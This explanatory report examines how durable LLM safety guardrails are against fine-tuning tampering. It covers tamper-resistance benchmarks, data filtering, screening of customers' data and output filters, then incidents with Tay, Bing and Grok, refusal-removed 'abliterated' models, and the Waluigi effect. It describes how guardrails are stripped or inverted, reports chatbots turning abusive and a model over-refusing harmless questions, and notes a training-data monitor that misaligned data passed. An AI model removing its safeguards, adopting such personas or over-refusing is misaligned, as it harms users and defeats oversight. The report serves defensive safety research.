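| Subject | No defence | TAR before tampering | TAR after tampering | Best rival method after tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 61.3% |
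| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 44.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 41.3% |

These are averages, and the protection lowered the models' accuracy on other subjects by 10.6 percentage points. TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals, which are closer to the problem of toxic language. After tampering, 63.9 percent of attempts to get a harmful reply succeeded against the TAR model, compared with 72.5 percent against the ordinary chat model. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 before any tampering.

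### What happened when others repeated the tests

An average over several runs can make a defence look stronger than it is, because someone who wants to remove a guardrail can keep trying and needs to succeed only once. If a defence fails in one run out of five, the chance of at least one failure in ten independent runs is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent.

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) found this weakness in TAR and in an earlier method, RepNoise, which trains a model so that its activations on harmful questions resemble random noise. RepNoise's developers had reported that their model still refused over 90 percent of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Qi and colleagues repeated the tests five times, changing only the random seed. In two settings, the worst run left the model almost as harmful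 as an undefended Llama 2 given the same training.

They also repeated three of TAR's original biology tests, five times each. The published results fell within the range they found, but in all three tests the highest accuracy was above 60 percent, close to the undefended model's. Other small changes to the tests weakened both defences further.

The first public version of TAR still had the knowledge it was supposed to withhold. It scored about 25 percent when the questions were in the benchmark's usual layout, but over 45 percent when the same questions were laid out as a chat. Its developers released a second version without this fault, but Qi and colleagues found that it often wrote nonsense in answer to innocent questions such as "What is microbiology?" It scored 4.8 percent on school mathematics problems, compared with 74.4 percent for the original model. It also fulfilled 32.2 percent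 of the unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench, up from 22.2 percent, so protecting one kind of knowledge had made the model less likely to refuse unsafe requests in general.

The two papers conflict less than they seem to. The first version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, and the tests that Qi and colleagues repeated lasted 1,000. The current version claims resistance to hundreds of steps, and most of its tests last 500. TAR may well slow a short or careless attempt to remove guardrails. Qi and colleagues recommend that developers limit their claims in this way, as safe makers do. One common safe rating means only that an expert with ordinary burglary tools couldn't open the safe within 15 minutes.

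### TamperBench

Until recently, each new defence came with its own tests, so nobody could tell which worked best. TamperBench puts models through the same nine kinds of tampering, including harmless fine-tuning that weakens safety by accident. For each combination of model and tampering, Hossain and colleagues tried 40 settings and kept the most damaging result, subject to a limit on how much ability the model could lose:

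worst case = highest *S* for which *C* ≥ 0.9 · *C*₀

*S* is the StrongREJECT score after tampering, *C* is the model's accuracy on a test of general knowledge and reasoning after tampering, and *C*₀ is its accuracy before tampering. The limit excludes models that comply with every request but can no longer give useful help. Without this limit, the setting with the highest StrongREJECT score for Qwen3 8B also cut the model's accuracy from 59 to 18 percent.

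Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, and all had worst-case scores above 0.74. The undefended 7- and 8-billion-parameter models scored between 0.86 and 0.90. In a smaller trial with one kind of tampering, Llama 3 70B scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion version, and Qwen3 32B scored 0.86, compared with 0.81. Larger models had lost less safety in some of the experiments with harmless data, but these results give no reason to expect size to protect a model from deliberate tampering.

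The benchmark also compared base models with their chat versions to see whether post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pre-training, makes a model harder to tamper with. The results differed between model families. Under malicious tampering, the chat version of Qwen3 4B averaged 0.76 and its base model 0.84, and other sizes showed a similar pattern. In the Llama 3 family, the chat versions usually scored higher than the base models. The difference was clearest at 1 billion parameters and very small at 3 and 8 billion.

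StrongREJECT measures how useful a model's answers are as well as whether it is willing to answer, which probably explains the Llama result. After tampering, the Llama base and chat models refused about equally often, but the chat models wrote better answers. The Qwen chat models refused more often than their base models and also gave poorer answers to harmful requests. Qwen's developer hasn't published details of its safety training, so we can't tell from this comparison which part of post-training made the difference.

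Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama 3 8B with added defences. TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, the largest improvement, but its accuracy on the test of general ability was about 18 percent, compared with 45 percent for the undefended model. Most of that drop came from wrong answers, and the rest from answers in the wrong format. A defence called CRL, which trains a model to separate its activations on harmful and harmless text, made no real difference against malicious tampering. But after harmless fine-tuning, the CRL model averaged 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the undefended one.

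Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences to three models, and none withstood the full set of tests without damaging the model. Some did better against much milder tampering, in which only 2 percent of the training data was harmful. A defence called Booster, with its settings adjusted for this case, reduced Qwen3 8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07. Built-in defences may therefore be more useful for protecting a business that has let a few bad examples into its training data than for stopping someone who is trying to make a model harmful.

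All these scores measure compliance with harmful requests, not how abusive the tampered models' language was. The benchmark also scores each model only after the tampering is over. *TamperTest*, a separate framework, tracks a model's behaviour throughout fine-tuning and combines the measurements into one number. That could catch sudden failures like Qwen3 8B's during harmless fine-tuning.

### Facts a model never learned

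TAR and RepNoise try to suppress something a model has already learned. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, instead kept models from learning it. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without documents relevant to biological weapons.

Reading hundreds of millions of documents with a language model would have cost too much, so the researchers filtered in two stages. A simple program first flagged documents containing at least two words from a list of technical terms. More than 90 percent of the collection passed this check and was kept. A small classifier then removed the flagged documents it classified as dangerous. The filtering used less than 1 percent of the computation needed to train a model. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, which was 8.4 percent of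 the main collection.

The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests but much worse on questions about dangerous biology. They still resisted learning this biology after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the filtered-out material, more than ten times as much as earlier defences had withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles didn't restore the knowledge either, though it quickly defeated circuit breakers.

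*Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that ten thousand steps cost only about $200 for a model of this size. O'Brien and colleagues think that finding the right training material would be harder than paying for the computing. The benchmark and documents they used had cost over $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material would probably take even more expertise to assemble.

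The filtered models could also use the missing knowledge when a question came with a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breakers largely prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood both further training and supplied passages at once.

### Why toxic language is different

There is much weaker evidence that filtering out toxic text in the same way would help guardrails survive further training. O'Brien and colleagues examined models that Maini and colleagues had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and other harmful material. These models didn't consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data.

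O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering training data affects knowledge and propensities (tendencies to behave in a certain way) differently. Detailed scientific facts come from a small number of documents, and a model that wasn't trained on those documents can't infer the facts from the rest of its data. An insult, by contrast, needs only common words and ordinary grammar. Even if a developer removes every abusive forum thread, the model can still learn from the remaining data what people look like, what they are ashamed of and how to write a rude sentence.

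A rough calculation shows how much more information it takes to restore facts than to restore an abusive manner. Suppose a model can write in 1,000 different manners, one of them abusive. Picking out that one takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, which a few examples could supply. Restoring 1,000 unrelated facts, each with 1,000 plausible answers, takes about 10,000 bits. These numbers are invented, but they are consistent with the earlier finding that ten toxic examples undid nearly half of DPO's effect on GPT-2. Abusive text is also easy to find, whereas a shortage of training material might hold up someone seeking dangerous biological knowledge.

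This explanation is still a hypothesis. Nobody has trained two otherwise identical models, one without a set of facts and the other without a manner of speaking, and then compared how quickly each learns what was left out.

### The case for leaving some toxic text in

Filtering toxic text makes a base model less toxic, as Welbl and colleagues showed, but it can also make the model worse at recognising toxicity. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), removing the most toxic 9 percent of a large text collection lowered the model's toxicity score on harmless prompts from 44.4 to 39.9. Its scores on four tests of recognising toxic text changed little, and the largest drop was 1.4 points.

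In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should judge training data by how the model behaves after all its training, and that by that measure some toxic text can help. They trained versions of Olmo 1B, a small open model, on the same clean web text plus text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, with 4chan making up 0 to 25 percent of the total. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. The table shows average Perspective scores on RealToxicityPrompts, multiplied by 100.

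| Treatment after pre-training | No 4chan text | 10 percent 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Weak steering | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Fine-tuning on example replies | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 29.7 | 13.0 |

Before treatment, the model trained partly on 4chan was much more toxic than the clean model, but after any of the four treatments it was less toxic than the clean model. The advantage was greatest with DPO and slight with fine-tuning on example replies. Steering worked best when 4chan made up about 10 percent of the training data, and helped less when the share was higher.

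Li and colleagues explain the result by how neatly a model separates toxicity from everything else. A model has to represent more traits than it has activations, so the directions for different traits overlap. For directions of length 1, they define the entanglement of trait *i* as its largest overlap with any other trait:

*E*ᵢ = max |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ|, over all *j* other than *i*

Overlap causes side effects because subtracting *αv*ᵢ from the activations changes the reading along *v*ⱼ by −*α*(*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ). Lowering the toxicity reading by 5 also lowers the other reading by 4 if the overlap is 0.8, but by only 2 if the overlap is 0.4. In a miniature model with 12 traits and four activations, a trait became less entangled as the researchers added more examples of it. They didn't measure entanglement directly in Olmo, but simple classifiers detected toxicity slightly more accurately from the activations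 of the model trained with 4chan text, which is consistent with a clearer toxicity direction.

Li and colleagues conclude that toxic text can help a developer suppress toxicity, but they didn't test whether the suppression survives further training. Removing it completely would leave a model with a score of about 46 instead of 31, so using toxic text also makes losing the guardrail more serious. The models were also small and were trained on at most 26 billion tokens.

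Their result is compatible with *Deep Ignorance*. A developer could leave instructions for making a pathogen out of the training data, because a model doesn't need to recognise them to be polite, but keep some abusive text so that the model learns a clear concept of abuse, which later training can suppress.

*AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, a research summary, reports that filtering individual tokens works better than deleting whole documents. It also describes an experiment in which adding artificial documents about well-behaved AI systems late in pre-training reduced misaligned behaviour from 45 to 9 percent. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a way to confine dangerous knowledge to certain weights during training, so that the developer can delete those weights afterwards. Toxic language, however, may be too closely tied to ordinary language to be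 confined in the same way.

### Screening customers' training data

A provider that hosts a model and keeps its weights also has trouble making guardrails last, because a customer's training examples can weaken them. But the provider sees the data before training starts, controls the finished model and can decline to release it.

The simplest check is to run the customer's examples through a toxicity classifier and reject those it flags. This would miss much of the risk, because harmful training sets, such as those made up of faulty code, may contain no toxic language. It would also reject some good data. Suppose 100 of a customer's 10,000 examples are abusive, and a classifier catches 95 percent of them but flags 5 percent of the others. It would flag 95 abusive examples and 495 acceptable ones. Since classifiers tend to mistake words such as "gay" for abuse, a charity training a chatbot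 to support gay teenagers could lose more of its data than most customers would.

A better check would predict what the examples will teach. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes prompts that tell a language model to do this by checking whether the data teaches a consistent malicious character and whether it expresses a broad attitude, such as disregard for the user. For each example, the model assesses whether many similar replies would contribute to emergent misalignment, so a reply can count as risky even if it contains no offensive words. Zhang and colleagues' ranking of harmless examples could serve a similar purpose.

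Careful screening of training data can fail. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic found that data can pass a monitor and still make a small research model misaligned.

### Testing the tuned model and filtering its replies

Providers also need to test each model after tuning it, even if they have already tested another model trained on the same data, because Fraser and colleagues found that safety can vary with the random seed alone.

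The fewer test questions a provider uses, the more likely it is to miss rare abusive replies. If a model gives an abusive reply to a fraction *p* of requests, the chance that *n* independent tests reveal none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A model that is abusive once in 200 replies has a 61 percent chance of passing all of 100 tests. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 1 percent, a provider needs about 300 tests with no failures.

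Some of the test questions should resemble the customer's own data, to catch conditional misbehaviour of the kind Dubiński and colleagues found. Testers should also score toxic language separately from compliance, because a tuned model can refuse more often and still write some nastier replies, as GPT-4o-mini did.

Filters outside the model have the advantage that fine-tuning doesn't change them. If a tuned model writes toxic replies at a rate *p* and the filter catches a share *c* of them, users see toxic replies at a rate of:

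*p* · (1 − *c*)

If a model writes toxic replies 0.1 percent of the time and a filter catches 90 percent of them, users see toxic replies 0.01 percent of the time. If fine-tuning raises the model's rate to 5 percent, users see them 0.5 percent of the time, which is much better than with no filter but still 50 times as often as before. The filter may also catch a smaller share if fine-tuning has given the model a new style of abuse, such as polite contempt in place of swearing. Providers can record how often the filter blocks replies from each customer's model, because a sudden rise suggests that the model is writing more toxic replies.

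A business that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can use all of these checks. It has to pay for them and maintain them itself, and nobody else will notice if it switches them off.

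## What has gone wrong in chatbots used by the public?

In the best-known cases of chatbots writing abuse in public, users found a gap in Microsoft's Tay, a researcher deliberately trained GPT-4chan on an abusive forum, Microsoft's Bing chatbot became hostile in long conversations, and xAI changed the instructions it gave Grok. None of these cases began with an outsider removing the guardrails from a safety-trained model. People often remove guardrails from open-weight models, but the reporting on those models is mostly about help with dangerous activities, with little about insults.

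| Chatbot | Layer at fault | Who caused the change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, March 2016 | Filters | Users, through their messages | Missing guardrail |
| GPT-4chan, June 2022 | Weights | The model's maker, on purpose | Training towards abuse, with no guardrail to remove |
| Bing, February 2023 | Behaviour trained into the weights | Nobody; long conversations exposed the weakness | Missing guardrail |
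| Grok, July 2025 | System prompt | xAI, by accident according to the company | The closest of the four to inversion |

### Tay

Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 as entertainment for Americans aged 18 to 24. Tay drew on its conversations with users to write its replies. Within 16 hours it had posted more than 96,000 tweets, some of them racist or sexist, and Microsoft suspended the account.

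In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Microsoft apologised for its chatbot's offensive tweets and took full responsibility. The company had built "a lot of filtering" and tested Tay with varied groups of users. It said a coordinated attack had exploited a vulnerability it had overlooked, but didn't identify the vulnerability. Many of the offensive tweets came from users telling Tay to repeat what they wrote. Repetition doesn't explain all of them, because Tay also denied the Holocaust when simply asked whether it had happened.

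Tay had safe, canned answers on some sensitive subjects, such as Eric Garner, whom New York police killed in 2014. Such answers protect only against subjects that someone has thought to list. Tay's failure came from a missing guardrail, since nobody switched the filters off. XiaoIce, a similar chatbot that 40 million people were using in China, had also reassured Microsoft, but the company's experience there didn't prepare it for Twitter.

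Microsoft responded by taking Tay offline. A week later, it put the chatbot back online by mistake during testing. Tay posted about smoking cannabis, then got stuck sending the same message several times a second, and Microsoft took it down again. The company released a different chatbot, Zo, that December.

### GPT-4chan

In May 2022 Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher and YouTuber, announced that he was fine-tuning GPT-J, an open-weight base model from the research group EleutherAI. He trained it on millions of posts from /pol/, a 4chan board known for hateful and extremist content. The resulting model wrote fluent posts in the board's style, many of them demeaning people for their race, sex or sexuality. In June Kilcher let the model post on the board without telling the other users, and it ran for days before they learned what it was.

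GPT-J had no safety training, so Kilcher had no guardrail to remove. His model was almost certainly more abusive than GPT-J, just as GPT-2 became more toxic when Gehman and colleagues trained it on toxic web text. The case shows how easily one person could make an abusive model in 2022, but not how much training on the same data would have weakened a safety-trained chatbot's guardrails.

Kilcher had also published the weights on Hugging Face. The site first restricted access and then disabled downloads, and its chief executive, Clément Delangue, joined the discussion on the model's page. More than 300 technology experts signed a petition condemning Kilcher's use of the bot. Disabling downloads stopped new users from getting the model from the site but did not affect copies that people already had.

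### Bing's hostile persona

Microsoft opened a preview of its new Bing chatbot on 7 February 2023. Within days, users were publishing conversations in which it had turned hostile or emotional. It compared an Associated Press reporter to Hitler and insulted his appearance. It told Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. GeekWire reported that Roose was so unsettled he couldn't sleep afterwards. Only the conversation with the Associated Press reporter clearly counts as toxic output, because Roose's was disturbing but contained little abuse.

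After a week, Microsoft explained in *The new Bing & Edge* that in sessions of 15 or more questions, users could provoke replies that were not "in line with our designed tone". It said this happened because a very long session could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and because the model sometimes copied the user's tone.

Reporters had also been pressing Bing about its own nature, and Lu and colleagues later found that such questions could make a model drift from its usual character. Nobody had altered the chatbot, so its training probably worked in short conversations and failed in long ones. Microsoft didn't publish scores for the model from before its safety training, so there is no baseline to show whether Bing had merely returned to its earlier behaviour.

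Microsoft's repair changed the software around the model. Microsoft mainly limited the length of conversations, Fortune (2023) reported, and Bing also began to decline questions it would have answered a week earlier, including questions about its own rules. Microsoft set the limit at six turns (a turn is one message and its reply) and let users choose a precise, balanced or creative tone. It later raised the limit to ten turns per conversation and 120 a day, according to Windows Central's *Everything new for Bing*.

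A turn limit helps only if the risk per turn grows as the conversation goes on. If every turn had the same 0.1 percent chance of producing abuse, a 30-turn conversation would go wrong about 3 percent of the time, and splitting it into five six-turn conversations would leave the total risk unchanged. But if nearly all the risk came after the fifteenth question, as Microsoft's account implies, a limit of six would remove most of it. The drawback was that people with long, harmless tasks had to keep starting again.

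### Grok

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, answers users publicly on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it praised Hitler, adopted a name that referred to him, and suggested that people with Jewish surnames were especially likely to spread hatred of white people. xAI deleted posts and switched off Grok's public replies that afternoon.

xAI published its explanation on X on 12 July. Late on 7 July, it had updated the software that feeds instructions to the public version of Grok, and the update brought back some old instructions. They told Grok not to worry about offending people who are politically correct, to match the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply as a human would. The company ran experiments to find which lines were responsible. It concluded that these ones had led Grok to put engaging the user ahead of its values, and to reinforce any hate speech already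 in the thread. The update was active for 16 hours. xAI removed the old code, restructured the system and promised to publish the new system prompt.

News reports at the time pointed to a different instruction, which xAI added to Grok's published prompt on 6 July and deleted on 8 July. It told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. The two explanations could both be true, since both sets of instructions encouraged the same kind of output, but only xAI could run the tests needed to distinguish between them.

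The company stressed that the fault was independent of the underlying language model. The change was indeed separate from the model, but neither the model's safety training nor output filtering stopped its effects from reaching the public. A model with stronger safety training might have refused to copy an extremist's tone whatever its instructions, and a filter on outgoing posts could have caught open praise of Hitler.

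The Grok case is the closest of the four to inversion. The system prompt, which normally helps keep a chatbot civil, directed Grok towards offensive output. The effect resembles what happened when Ouyang and colleagues told InstructGPT to be biased. If xAI had only deleted the prompt, Grok would have fallen back on its trained behaviour. xAI published no comparison with Grok's base model, so it is unknown whether Grok became more toxic than that model.

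In May 2025 Grok inserted claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, began publishing its prompts and promised to review changes more strictly. Those measures didn't prevent another fault in Grok's instructions in July. In November 2025 Grok repeated, in French, a false claim common among Holocaust deniers about the gas chambers at Auschwitz, and Paris prosecutors added the posts to an existing investigation of X. In January 2026 there was a scandal over users having Grok undress women and children in photographs, and xAI restricted its image editing after regulators in several countries intervened.

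### The market in unrestricted models

The owners of those four chatbots could withdraw or repair them, but no owner can do that for the copies of open-weight models that people modify and pass on. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report from May, counted over 6,000 models on Hugging Face whose refusals someone had removed by one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024. Removing refusals used to take an expert, but free software now does it in minutes on an ordinary computer.

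Companies have started to sell models with guardrails removed. Abliteration, a start-up founded in Palo Alto in 2025, offers what it calls AI that "doesn't say no". Wright (2026) reported in September, in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, that the company's main product is a version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, with the refusals taken out. The company says the model's other abilities are unchanged. A spokesperson said its models still won't write text describing child sexual abuse material or self-harm.

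In October Abliteration added a cheaper model, based on one from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and advertised that it retains no inputs or outputs. Wright (2026) notes in *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI‘* that the launch came days after researchers disclosed two serious flaws in PHP, the programming language used by roughly seven in ten websites.

Abliteration sells its models chiefly for security testing. People who defend computer systems need to test attacks on them, and ordinary chatbots often refuse to help. Many of Anthropic's customers complained in June that Claude Fable 5 was refusing harmless questions about cybersecurity and biology. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that unrestricted models can also help catch criminals. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre supported by the US Department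 of Homeland Security, thinks they can be useful for simulating terrorist attacks.

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote one of the free tools for removing refusals, objects to a very small number of companies deciding what is acceptable. He thinks unrestricted models will entrench the powerful if nobody else can have them. He sees a model as a tool, like a search engine, even when criminals use it.

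Critics reply that the same tool is now available to people who could never have made it themselves. In Stokel-Walker (2026), *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Alan Woodward of the University of Surrey concedes that determined criminals can remove safeguards on their own, but he distinguishes this from giving everyone the finished product. The news site TechCrunch found that Abliteration's AI would write code to steal saved passwords and help with growing a dangerous pathogen. When Anthropic removed GLM-5.3's guardrails in its own tests, the altered model complied with every harmful request in one set. The models that can be altered this way are also getting better. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reported in October that China's embrace of open-weight models is narrowing its gap with the United States.

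The evidence of misuse is anecdotal because these models run on people's own computers, where nobody else can see the prompts. NPR cites a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" AI, and accounts on X that had generated pornography.

Security testing is the sellers' strongest argument, but it doesn't justify everything they sell. A tester needs a model that will discuss attacks on computers, but not one that will also explain how to grow a pathogen. Abliteration's two remaining limits show that a seller can restrict particular subjects if it wants to. This objection doesn't affect Weidmann's argument about power, which doesn't depend on security work. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped make it possible to remove refusals, told Stokel-Walker that he feels torn.

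The few available observations suggest that altering these models removes their guardrails against toxic language rather than reversing them. Hunter was most disturbed by altered models that stayed bubbly and friendly while praising a user's idea of building a bomb, since they no longer refused requests like this but were still polite. The "uncensored" Gemma 2 that Hawkins and colleagues tested was barely more toxic than the original chat version, which also suggests removal. An unrestricted model will still probably produce abuse if asked. ADL, the American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, warns that open models often lack protection against abuse once someone has downloaded and modified them.

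### Who answers for a modified model?

The company that runs a hosted chatbot is fairly clearly responsible for its output, and Microsoft and xAI both apologised for what their chatbots had written. Responsibility is harder to assign for an altered open-weight model, which may involve an original developer, someone who retuned it, a website that distributes it and a business that offers it to customers.

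The European Union's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model. Providers have to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, and those with the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission explains when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider too. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into training the original:

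computation for the modification > ⅓ × computation for the original model

The new provider's duties then cover only the modification. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the Commission substitutes a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for a model that poses systemic risk.

Hardly any of the tampering in the research literature would come near this threshold. A common estimate of training computation is 6 × parameters × tokens. By that estimate, fine-tuning a model with 8 billion parameters on 300 million tokens, the amount O'Brien and colleagues used against their filtered models, takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations. The lower of the two substitute thresholds is about 2,300 times higher, at 3.3 × 10²². Even the reinforcement learning that produced InstructGPT used far less than a third of the computation of GPT-3's pre-training, and editing out a model's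 refusals takes less than that.

The Commission acknowledged that few modifications would currently meet its threshold. Computation is a reasonable measure of the ability a modification adds to a model, but a poor measure of the safety it removes. Someone who falls below the threshold is still subject to other laws. The Act has separate rules for finished AI systems, and ordinary laws on threats or incitement apply to what people publish.

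Meta's licence for Llama 3.3, from December 2024, deals with the problem by contract. Users may modify the model and own their modifications, but they may not deliberately remove its safety measures or use it to harass, threaten or bully people. Meta supplies the model without warranty, and users must cover Meta's costs if a third party brings a claim over their use or distribution of it. Meta can end the licence of anyone who breaks the terms, and that person must then delete the model.

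Meta's licence passes responsibility to whoever retunes the model, but Meta would have to find that person to enforce it. Anyone the altered model abuses can't enforce the licence, because they aren't a party to it. Other developers set fewer conditions. OpenAI, for example, released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that also disclaims liability but doesn't list forbidden uses.

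Wright reports that no US federal policy requires developers to build particular safeguards into their models, and that the government's voluntary pre-release checks exempt open-source models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a review of the rules in several jurisdictions, found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when or how to release an advanced model openly.

That leaves much of the practical control with the sites that distribute models. Hugging Face prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. In early October it took down one altered version of GLM-5.3 that its maker had advertised for cyberattacks, but similar models stayed up, and the company didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about the difference. A model without refusals isn't necessarily designed for attacks, so in most cases it is debatable whether the policy applies.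 A commentary in Tech Policy Press argues that US law could ban open-weight models that fail a safety assessment, since most people get them through hosting sites and cloud companies that American courts can reach. The commentary acknowledges that companies and customers abroad would be harder to reach and proposes cooperating with China to deal with them.

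## Does better safety training make a model easier to turn?

Developers usually respond to failures like these with more safety training. A few researchers have argued that this could backfire, because a model that has learned the difference between good and bad behaviour more precisely may be easier to push from one to the other. On this view, a safety-trained model takes less effort than an untrained one to reach the same level of abuse. That is a stronger claim than saying people can remove or invert guardrails, since nearly any chatbot will turn abusive under enough tampering or prompting. So far, the evidence supports some of the researchers' reasoning, but not their conclusion.

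### The alignment paradox

West and Aydin (2024) named the best-known version of this argument in *The AI Alignment Paradox*, an opinion column that the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM* published in 2025. They argue that knowing what is good requires knowing what is bad, so safety training sharpens a model's internal distinction between the two and separates it from everything else the model represents. This may make it easier to flip the model's behaviour without changing its other abilities. They call this flip "sign-inversion".

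They describe three ways to turn a model. Someone with access to the model could change its internal state by steering or fine-tuning it. Someone without access could write prompts that push the model into a bad character. Or someone could leave the chatbot unchanged and have a second model rewrite its replies to express opposite values. This wouldn't remove or invert the chatbot's own guardrails, but readers would see the same abuse.

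The column gives examples but no measurements. Its premise that a well-behaved model also knows what bad behaviour looks like is well supported. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a multiple-choice test in which GPT-5.2, acting as a normal assistant, picked the misaligned answer less than 1 percent of the time. When the researchers asked what a misaligned AI would choose, it picked that answer 99 percent of the time. But the second figure measures only the model's knowledge, because the model was doing what the researchers asked.

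Whether a sharper distinction is easier to cross depends on how far the model has to move. Suppose a single reading inside the model determines its behaviour, and a reply is abusive when the reading is above 0. Before any steering, the readings follow a bell curve centred on −1. In a model with a sharp line they have a spread (standard deviation) of 0.5, and in a model with a blurred line they have a spread of 2. Steering adds the same amount to every reading, with these results:

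| Amount added | Abusive replies, sharp line | Abusive replies, blurred line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 30.9% |
| 0.5 | 15.9% | 40.1% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 97.7% | 69.1% |

The sharp model is safer than the blurred one under weak steering but less safe under strong steering, so the paradox can occur. But training can also separate good from bad by moving the two further apart. If it moved the centre of the blurred model's readings from −1 to −3, adding 2 would make 30.9 percent of replies abusive instead of 69.1 percent.

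Experiments on steering fit this second possibility better. Braun and colleagues could hardly make recent chat models more toxic until the steering was strong enough to ruin their text, whereas reversed controls readily made GPT-2 more toxic. If the paradox held, the recent models should have been easier to turn. However, the studies used different models, methods and tasks, so safety training may not be the only reason for the difference.

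### Building values in from the start

To avoid this problem, Aydin and West have since proposed rewriting the pre-training text so that it conveys values from the first token. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, 2025) argues that values are now easy to remove because developers add them after a model has learned its skills.

The rewritten text would have a consistent first-person narrator who reads books, learns from teachers and talks to family members. It would progress from simple to complex material, so the model would train on definitions of honesty before difficult ethical dilemmas. Aydin and colleagues expect this to make the model's knowledge, skills and values much harder to separate.

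The paper lists several drawbacks. A developer would have to choose the values at the start, and businesses might find the model harder to adapt to other purposes. Existing language models would also have to rewrite a huge amount of text. The paper is a proposal and reports no experiment.

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens each. The safety material included harmful web text rewritten to explain the danger, examples of refusals and, in some versions, warning tags on harmful passages. One model received this material from the start, another after 20 percent of training and a third after 60 percent. A fourth was trained only on safe text.

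The earlier in training the safety material began, the more cleanly a linear probe could tell safe text from harmful text in the model's activations. Robustness to automated attacks didn't simply fall as this separation improved, so the results don't show that clear separation makes a model easier to turn. The model that received the material from the beginning resisted attacks less well than the models that started 20 or 60 percent of the way through training, but so did the model trained only on safe text.

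These results only partly support the idea of starting with the first token. With ordinary text generation, the base models that started at 20 or 60 percent were the safest, and the one trained only on safe text was the least safe. After fine-tuning on harmless mathematics problems, the models that started at 0 or 20 percent did best. The experiment used small models and measured compliance with harmful requests, so it doesn't show how easily a large chatbot would become abusive.

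### The Waluigi effect

In *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, published on the forum LessWrong, Cleo Nardo (2023) claims that after a language model is trained to have a desirable trait, it becomes easier to get the exact opposite out of it. The name comes from Nintendo's Mario games, in which Waluigi is the spiteful rival of Luigi, one of the heroes.

Nardo gives several reasons, all based on the text that models learn from. Rules tend to appear where people break them. A forum that bans discussion of pink elephants has probably had trouble with people discussing them, and a model can learn to associate any rule with people breaking it. Stories also tend to pair a hero with a villain who has the opposite traits. In *101 Dalmatians*, for example, the kind, dog-loving couple soon meet Cruella De Vil.

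The remaining reason is that specifying a character's traits takes a lot of information, but reversing them takes very little. Suppose a character has 20 traits, each chosen from 1,000 possibilities. Naming the traits takes about 200 bits, and specifying whether the character has each trait or its opposite takes another 20. After that, a single extra bit could specify that every trait is reversed.

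This argument is weaker for toxicity than for an elaborate character. A base model has already learned what rudeness is from its pre-training text and readily writes insults, so safety training does little to make a rude character easier to specify.

Nardo also conjectured that long conversations tend to end with the chatbot playing the bad character. A bad character can pretend to be good, so a polite reply is weak evidence against it, while one openly hostile reply almost rules out the good character. Nardo's main example was Bing's chatbot, which turned rude in published conversations and didn't become polite again.

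### Objections on the forum

Readers pointed out an error in this argument. Suppose Luigi always writes the letter A, Waluigi writes A or B with equal probability, and each starts with a weight of 50 percent. Each A doubles the odds that the character is Luigi. After ten As, Waluigi's weight is 1/(1 + 2¹⁰), or 1 in 1,025. The chance of ever seeing a B is only 50 percent, because Luigi starts with half the weight and never writes one.

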